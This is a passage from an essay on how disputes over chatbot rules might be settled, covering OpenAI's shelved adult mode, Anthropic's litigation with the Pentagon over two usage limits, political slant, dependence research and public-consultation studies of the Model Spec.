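The employees' doubts were partly about priorities. Someone can think erotica is harmless and still want a company with OpenAI's ambitions to put its engineers on something else. Nobody in The Next Web's account argued that producing sexual fiction is wrong in itself. People who do think so got the result they wanted, though OpenAI hadn't paid them and, as far as its published reasons show, didn't act on their objection. Adults who had been looking forward to the feature got no compensation for losing it.

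### Anthropic's two limits

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. The department was already using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history of the relationship. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

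That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Some of Anthropic's reasons were practical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a use could be lawful even though the law should have prevented it. But the company also said that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If Claude became more reliable, Amodei's first argument would weaken, but this one might not.

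The government's case was about who decides how the military may use a model. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. The department objected to a supplier writing those limits into a contract. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would need to call them in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that an army can't plan around software if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

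Even someone who distrusts Hegseth can make a democratic argument for the department's position, because voters can remove a president who abuses surveillance but can't remove Anthropic's executives. Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He replied that it could make them with another supplier's model, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### What the government did, and what the courts said

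On February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would either declare it a supply chain risk or force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. The first option would treat Claude as a danger to national security, and the second would treat it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies like the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

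Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | District court, San Francisco | Paused the government's ban |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to pause the designation under a 2018 procurement law |
| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Found unlawful retaliation and set aside the designation under an older law |
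| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The department was free to choose another vendor, and she had written in March that it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She also found that Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The two limits were written promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

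The majority on the appeals court in Washington held that training a model not to do certain tasks counts as manipulation under the 2018 law. That law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, while the older law requires an "adversary", as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Under this law, then, it doesn't matter whether a company limits its model out of self-interest or principle. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon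 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but this ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

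On November 20 Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he describes are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations.

### OpenAI's agreement with the department

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department as the break with Anthropic became public. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He had just lost the customer to a rival, so his memo is weak evidence of how strict OpenAI's limits are, but it does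 suggest that both had presented the deal as including some protections.

Some OpenAI employees took Anthropic's side in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities two weeks after the break. The OpenAI employees may have supported Anthropic without objecting to their own company's contract with the government, but that contract evidently didn't persuade all of OpenAI's employees to side with the government.

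### Was Anthropic holding out for more money?

The authors in the Bartz settlement got only one offer, which made it hard to tell those who wanted more money from those who objected on principle. Anthropic kept the two limits even as the amount it stood to lose grew. At first it risked a contract worth up to $200 million. After the designation, it gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company later put its losses in the billions, an estimate no court has confirmed.

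The emails between Amodei and Michael, in which they traded drafts of contract language, also don't look like haggling over a fee. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes that the fight was over guardrails. Amodei would presumably have given the same answer if the department had doubled the contract's value and kept the words "all lawful uses".

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic acted on principle, but it also had self-interested reasons to keep the limits. It markets itself as the careful AI company, and could have lost employees and customers if it had dropped them. It may also have expected to win in court. Refusing a threat is also different from refusing an offer, since giving in to a threat invites more threats.

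If the department had no plans for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, accepting the limits would have restricted it little in the short run. It refused because it objected to a vendor setting the terms. It also had an interest in the precedent, since every other supplier was watching.

An earlier problem between Anthropic and the government had been much easier to fix. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for public health work. Anthropic had no objection to the model answering the agency's prompts, so ending the refusals resolved the dispute.

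### Where the money stopped

In both disputes, the money on offer would have gone to the developer. Suppose a woman fears that the government will use AI to search her messages. If Anthropic had signed, it would have earned up to $200 million, while she would have received nothing and been more afraid. Anthropic refused and lost the contract, but she still has no compensation and may be no safer if another company's model can do the same work.

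She might have a personal stake in surveillance, but most others who joined the argument don't claim one. Catholic theologians told the appeals court that Anthropic's position conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A bigger contract for Anthropic would give them no reason to change their reading of that teaching.

The adult mode would likewise have earned OpenAI subscription revenue, and perhaps benefited its investors and employees by raising the company's value. A parent worried about the age check would have received none of that money.

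Low expected revenue gave OpenAI a reason to keep its rule on erotica, and several other objections also supported keeping it. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its limits despite having a financial reason to drop them. The prospect of money therefore helps predict what a developer will do, but not reliably, and it did not show in either case whether the critics' objections were about interest or principle.

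### Prices still matter

A skeptic could reply that this expects too much of money, since critics of a chatbot mostly want the company to change its rules, and companies do consider revenue and reputation when they write those rules. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody paid the people who objected to an adult mode, because they got their way when the feature became a bad investment.

This is largely right about how companies decide. Reputation makes even moral disapproval a business risk. An investor who fears for OpenAI's brand may have no objection to erotica, but he knows that some customers do. Dworkin wanted to keep external preferences like theirs out of public decisions, but a company has no such rule and will count them if they affect sales.

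Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adult mode would earn $60 million a year and cost $100 million in lawsuits and lost business, so the company shelves it. Two years later, a better age check has cut the expected cost to $40 million, and the company launches the mode and makes $20 million. Parents have less to worry about than before, but someone who thinks the fiction is wrong still has the same objection. The first decision gave him the outcome he wanted, but for financial reasons that had little to do with his argument. OpenAI could reverse its actual decision in the same way, since it only postponed the feature.

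Financial pressure also favors whoever can impose the largest costs. Investors could make OpenAI listen in a way that a single worried parent could not. The government could cut off Anthropic's sales to a whole industry. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials warned the designation will discourage other developers from setting limits at all. They wrote that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation.

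If they are right, the next company may accept "all lawful uses" without arguing publicly. The theologians and the employees who filed briefs would still disagree with the government, though the dispute would look settled from the contract alone. They would also have lost the only party to the negotiations that had been making their case.

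## What is left once payment and personal choice have done what they can?

People who only want a chatbot to treat them differently don't need compensation if they can change a setting or switch to a competitor. A reader who finds a model's stories too tame can turn on an adult mode, if the company offers one, and a reader who doesn't want adult stories can leave it off. Neither has to persuade the other. But these choices don't help someone who thinks the company shouldn't offer an adult mode to anyone.

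### Choice as a way to sort objections

An opt-in setting, much like an offer of money, separates people who don't want a feature themselves from people who think no one should have it. Once the feature is off for them, only the second group still has a reason to complain.

In some ways choice works better than payment. The 100 million users who each lose 50 cents to needless refusals will never negotiate over it, but each could change a setting in a few seconds. The company doesn't have to find them or estimate what their time is worth, and nobody gains by holding out for a better offer. A setting is also less likely to insult people than the payments offered to the Swiss villagers, because it doesn't put a price on anything.

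The developer determines how much of this choice exists. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, gives every rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company wants a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults. The table shows how this works for five rules in the October 2025 edition.

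| Rule | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Avoid swearing | Any user, even indirectly, for example by asking the model to talk like a pirate |
| Don't insult people | A user who explicitly asks, for example for a comic "roast" |
| Be objective | A user or business customer who explicitly asks for something else |
| Don't write explicit erotica | Only OpenAI |
| Don't produce hateful content about protected groups | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the rulebook |

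Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly has a few prohibitions that no instruction can override and many defaults that businesses and users can adjust within limits.

Under both sets of rules, a user who finds political answers too cautious can ask for a one-sided essay. An adult who wanted explicit fiction from ChatGPT in October 2025 had no such option. OpenAI wrote that many users and businesses had asked for a "grown-up mode" since the rulebook's first edition in May 2024, and that it was exploring one. In the meantime, the rulebook gave an example of how to answer a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The example answer kept the sexual tension but left out the explicit parts.

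That adult could use another company's chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that rivals including xAI had already introduced more sexually explicit companions when OpenAI announced its plan for erotica. OpenAI's own rules also rely on competition. They let businesses that build products on its models restrict them heavily, on the theory that those with "overly restrictive rules on end users will be less competitive". Competition helps less when someone's bank or employer has chosen the chatbot, because the business's instructions outrank the user's and few people change banks over a chatbot.

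### Where choice fails

Choice works badly when it harms someone other than the person choosing. Someone who wants help writing malware will pick the most permissive model available, and the owner of the server they attack will have no say. The women whose photographs Grok altered would have been no safer if they had avoided Grok themselves. Many of OpenAI's fixed rules cover cases like these.

Children are a second problem. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles for users aged 13 to 17 that the company added to its rulebook in December 2025. They help only if the software recognizes that a user is a teenager, which it never did in Common Sense Media's week of tests. A parent can also keep an adult mode off the family computer but has no say over a classmate's phone.

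Political disputes are even harder to resolve, because people can't opt out of the effects of other people's votes. If a popular model nudges its users toward one party, people who have never used it still live under the government those users help elect. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* describes such political harms as effects of deploying AI across a whole society, unlike a single toxic answer, which a developer can fix in the model.

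Finally, many people never change the settings, and OpenAI itself calls a model's defaults "powerful". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 3 percent of them change how it handles politics. The company has then decided for the other 97 million. Some of them are happy with the default, but others don't know they can change it, and users who haven't noticed a slant have no reason to look for a setting.

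A person who isn't satisfied with being able to turn a feature off for themselves may still be protecting an interest. The college students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok were saying something close to "no one should have this", because it made their own lives worse. A parent may say the same about an adult mode, and a candidate who expects to lose votes may say it about a slanted model. Offering people a choice can therefore make an interest look like a principle, as offering money did when people refused it in order to bargain.

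### Four reasons to keep objecting

After every reasonable payment and setting has been offered, some people still object because they have a different idea of how people ought to live. People can also keep objecting because they disagree about the facts, their side stands to lose power, or they don't believe what the company tells them.

| Source of the objection | Example | What might end it |
|---|---|---|
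| Disputed facts | Does erotic chat make people dependent? | Better evidence |
| A contest for power | Which party does a slanted model help? | Winning, or a rule that binds both sides |
| Distrust of the developer | Does the age check work as well as the company claims? | Outside inspection |
| Values | Is sexual fiction degrading even if it harms nobody? | A change of mind about what is good |

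The last column matters because treating every lasting objection as a clash of values would mean giving up on the objections in the first three rows. Few people fit into only one row. A mother who opposes an adult mode may doubt the age check, believe that heavy users become lonely, and think the material is wrong anyway.

### Does erotic chat cause dependence?

Researchers have studied dependence on chatbots in general, with mixed results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Those who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

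But the participants chose how long to chat, beyond a short daily minimum, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to chat more. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 1,100 Character.AI users, has the same problem. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively and had little support from other people.

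De Freitas and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. These effects were short-term, though, so both findings could be true. A chatbot could make someone less lonely for an evening without being good for them if they use it every night.

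None of the three studies isolated sexual conversation, so the question that OpenAI's advisers raised about an adult mode is still open. OpenAI could answer it by giving the feature to a random half of the verified adults who ask for it, making the others wait six months, and comparing how the two groups sleep, work and see their friends. The experiment would be hard to justify for people who are already in distress, and six months may be too short to detect a slow change. Still, evidence could settle the question for many people, and critics who care mainly about dependence would have a reason to accept the answer.

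### Whose side does a slanted model help?

Chatbots can change people's minds, so a dispute over their political slant is more than symbolic. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The same techniques tended to make the models' statements less accurate.

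In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during real campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters around 10 points.

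These models had instructions to persuade, whereas the usual complaint about ChatGPT is that its ordinary answers lean one way. A smaller experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2025), *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, comes closer to that complaint. About 300 Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar political topics and divided up a city's budget with help from a model that leaned left, leaned right or had no added slant. People moved toward the slant of the model they used, even when it ran against their own party. The researchers deliberately made the slant strong, so a mild one might have much less effect.

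A model can thus push voters in either direction, which gives each party a legitimate reason to care which way it slants. Better facts won't end that conflict. If a perfect study showed that a chatbot's answers made Republicans lose one vote in 200, Republicans would object more loudly, and some Democrats would start arguing that private companies should be left alone. One way to test whether a critic cares about neutrality or about winning is to ask whether they would make the same complaint if the slant favored their own side.

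Some people pass that test. In the Stanford study, both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-leaning slant, which is hard to explain if people only want to help their own side. But ordinary users have less at stake than parties and officials, who write the rules for government contracts and bring most of the public complaints. The motives of parties and officials are harder to measure, because people in a campaign won't tell a pollster that they want a chatbot biased in their favor.

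### Do people believe the company?

People can agree on a rule and still disagree about whether to trust the company to keep it. When Altman announced the plan for erotica, he said that OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental health problems of ChatGPT users. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, replied in an essay that DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprinted. Adler wrote that Altman had given little evidence that the risks were gone, and he wanted the company to prove that they were.

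Adler described a text-adventure game built on OpenAI's models in which, by one analysis, more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". OpenAI prohibited erotic uses after months of debate. Adler didn't object to erotica. According to the essay, the staff worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, and they had no good tools for managing it. Neither a larger fee for OpenAI nor an off switch for Adler would have addressed his concern, but published data might have.

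Persuasion raises a similar problem. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would stop testing its models before release for whether they could persuade or manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). It would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and monitor how people used the models. That may be a sensible way to catch a campaign that breaks the rules, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what it finds because they can't monitor other people's chats.

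OpenAI has made promises that address some of this distrust. It has committed never to use its hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity, and says it aims to design answers for the user's benefit rather than to increase revenue or time on the site. Publishing the rulebook also lets people check whether a strange answer is a mistake or follows policy. None of this reassures someone who thinks the company would break its promises if enough money were at stake.

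In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Handing a disputed rule to a regulator would therefore not satisfy everyone who distrusts OpenAI.

### What a thousand people wanted from ChatGPT

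OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence on values, from the company's attempt to consult the public. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. One request asked for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini, with explicit language allowed, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*.

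For every request, participants ranked four answers and explained why. OpenAI had generated three of them to represent a range of opinions, and its GPT-4o model wrote the fourth. A newer model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, so that the researchers could see where its rankings differed from the participants'.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Two of the three disputes discussed here were therefore in areas where the public and the company differed most.

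The 80 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because OpenAI chose the requests and the model that did the ranking had already been trained on human preference data. The model's agreement with people may partly reflect what it had learned about their preferences rather than what the rulebook says. OpenAI acknowledges this and says no unbiased reading of the rulebook is possible.

The company then drafted changes, some by having a model look for patterns in the disagreements and some by having a researcher read what people had written. Its staff decided which to adopt, and were less likely to accept a change to a high-level rule than to a low-level one. They didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

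One change OpenAI adopted clarified that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording, as reproduced in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), kept that condition and added that the rule applies to any topic, including a specific politician, party or campaign.

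OpenAI turned down two permissive ideas. Many participants wanted the model to tailor political content to particular audiences, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports. The company thought tailoring would make it too easy to target individual voters on a large scale. It said it already agreed with allowing erotica in principle but needed to do more research and product work.

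In both cases the company disagreed with the public mainly over risk. A participant comparing four versions of a honeymoon story has no reason to think about a 14-year-old who lies about her age, and OpenAI lists this as a limitation of the study. Some of the people who wanted the story might have changed their minds if they had seen how often age checks fail. The results show that many people don't mind the material itself, but they don't show what those people would decide after weighing the risks as well.

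### Disagreement that more information wouldn't remove

A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at why people preferred one answer to another. Participants scored criteria for a good answer from −10, for something the model should avoid, to +10, for something it should do. They could also add their own criteria. After the researchers removed unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests remained.

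In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants gave positive average scores both to stating "a clear moral objection" to discrimination and to keeping a neutral tone that doesn't scold. They differed over whether a machine should tell a person that he is behaving badly, and presumably not over what the request meant or any facts about hiring.

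Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each request, with up to four popular criteria that don't conflict. For the manager, it includes a warning about legal penalties and a challenge to the stereotype, but neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it leaves out one of the things people disagreed about.

Even a good summary of the group's views predicts individual preferences poorly. In a second round with 982 people, the researchers scored new answers against the criteria. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Badly written criteria and close comparisons explain some of the error, but the researchers concluded that some participants held "sometimes irreconcilable" views about what a good answer should do.

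Another study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), analyzed ratings by 1,095 people, with about three people rating each answer. Ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3 percent of cases. This figure doesn't show how large the disagreements were, because a 4 and a 5 on the five-point scale count as a difference, just as a 1 and a 5 do. A gap between 4 and 5 might only reflect one rater's habit of never giving top marks.

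The requests that divide people most are more informative than the overall rate. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) uses 15 of them, taken from OpenAI's data, in a small study with computer science students. In one, a user wants bullet points that praise arranged marriage over love marriage for a talk at a mosque, with divorce statistics and no Western criticism. In another, a creationist parent wants a note demanding that a teacher stop covering evolution.

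Even if a model gets the divorce statistics right, people will still disagree about whether it should write a one-sided talk on request. Some will think a speaker is entitled to the same help with his argument that a human speechwriter would give him. Others will worry about the young women in the audience. That worry is partly about harm, so more facts might reduce it, but they probably wouldn't eliminate it.

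### What each dispute is mostly about

The largest part of the remaining dispute over refusals appears to be about facts. People who want fewer refusals generally agree with people who want more that a model should help a microbiologist with an experiment and shouldn't help a terrorist with one. They disagree about how much a particular answer would help the terrorist, and about how often the model mistakes one for the other. This judgment is fairly firm for fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a model can often get better both at helping legitimate users and at refusing dangerous ones. It is weaker for requests like the manager's, which account for a small part of refusals but a lot of the argument.

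The contest for power seems to be the largest part of the political dispute, though this judgment is tentative. OpenAI's participants agreed strongly with its principles on objectivity. On universal basic income, they wanted the model to give arguments on both sides rather than take a one-sided stance. If people mostly agree that a model should be fair, they are fighting over who decides what fair means, and the winner gains an advantage in elections. But people's ideas about fairness also depend on their politics, so a sincere disagreement over values can look exactly like a grab for power, and no study has yet separated the two.

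The dispute over sexual content is the one most plausibly about values, but more of the public argument is still about facts and distrust. If an age check worked nearly perfectly and a long experiment found no dependence, the objections from OpenAI's advisers and from Adler would mostly disappear, and the remaining objectors would be people who think the material is bad in itself. Any estimate of their number would be a guess, because researchers have asked people whether a model should write erotica, but not whether those who say no would change their answer if nobody came to harm.

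It is therefore too early to say, for any of the three disputes, that what remains is mostly a disagreement about what is good. That claim is probably false for refusals, though it may prove true for sexual content once someone does the research.

### Ways to decide the rest

Some disagreement over values will remain, and the company still has to ship a model that either writes the story or doesn't. A majority vote is the most familiar way to decide. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this model performed at least as well as the company's standard version. The main objection, which the same article raises, is that the majority's principles then govern the model even for users who voted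 against them. Dworkin would add that a majority shouldn't get to take away an adult's reading because it disapproves of his taste. The organizers partly avoided the problem by leaving out statements on which the main groups of voters disagreed, such as whether the common good should come before individual rights, but those are the questions that people need a vote to decide.

A compromise gives each side part of what it wants. Examples include OpenAI's train story, which is steamy but not explicit, and an adult mode that stays off until a verified adult turns it on. Moral trade can produce others. But when a compromise is reached by splitting the difference, it depends on what each side demands. If one group asks for no sexual content and another asks for explicit fiction, the compromise might be mild romance. If the first group then demands that the model refuse to mention sex at all, even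 in answers about health, the compromise becomes stricter, though nobody has given a new reason. People who start with a moderate position lose out, so they learn to start with an extreme one next time.

The company can also delegate the decision to people it trusts to think carefully. OpenAI mostly does this now. Anyone on its staff can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and a group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely. That is encouraging, but these people all chose to work at OpenAI, and nobody outside the company elected them or can remove them. Consulting the public doesn't fix this by itself. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that people in such exercises provide input but "are not empowered to influence the final configuration"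 of the models. An independent panel whose rulings bound the company would partly address the problem, but someone would still have to choose its members, and Democrats might not trust a panel that Republicans trusted.

The last option is to let each provider decide and let users choose among them. Altman defended the plan for erotica by saying that OpenAI isn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). A company in a free society has a good claim to make that decision, and its competitors can make a different one. But this procedure isn't neutral between the two sides. If four large companies refuse to write explicit fiction and a fifth agrees, an adult who wants it can go to the fifth. Someone who believes that no one should have it doesn't get what he wants, even though four of the five companies refused.
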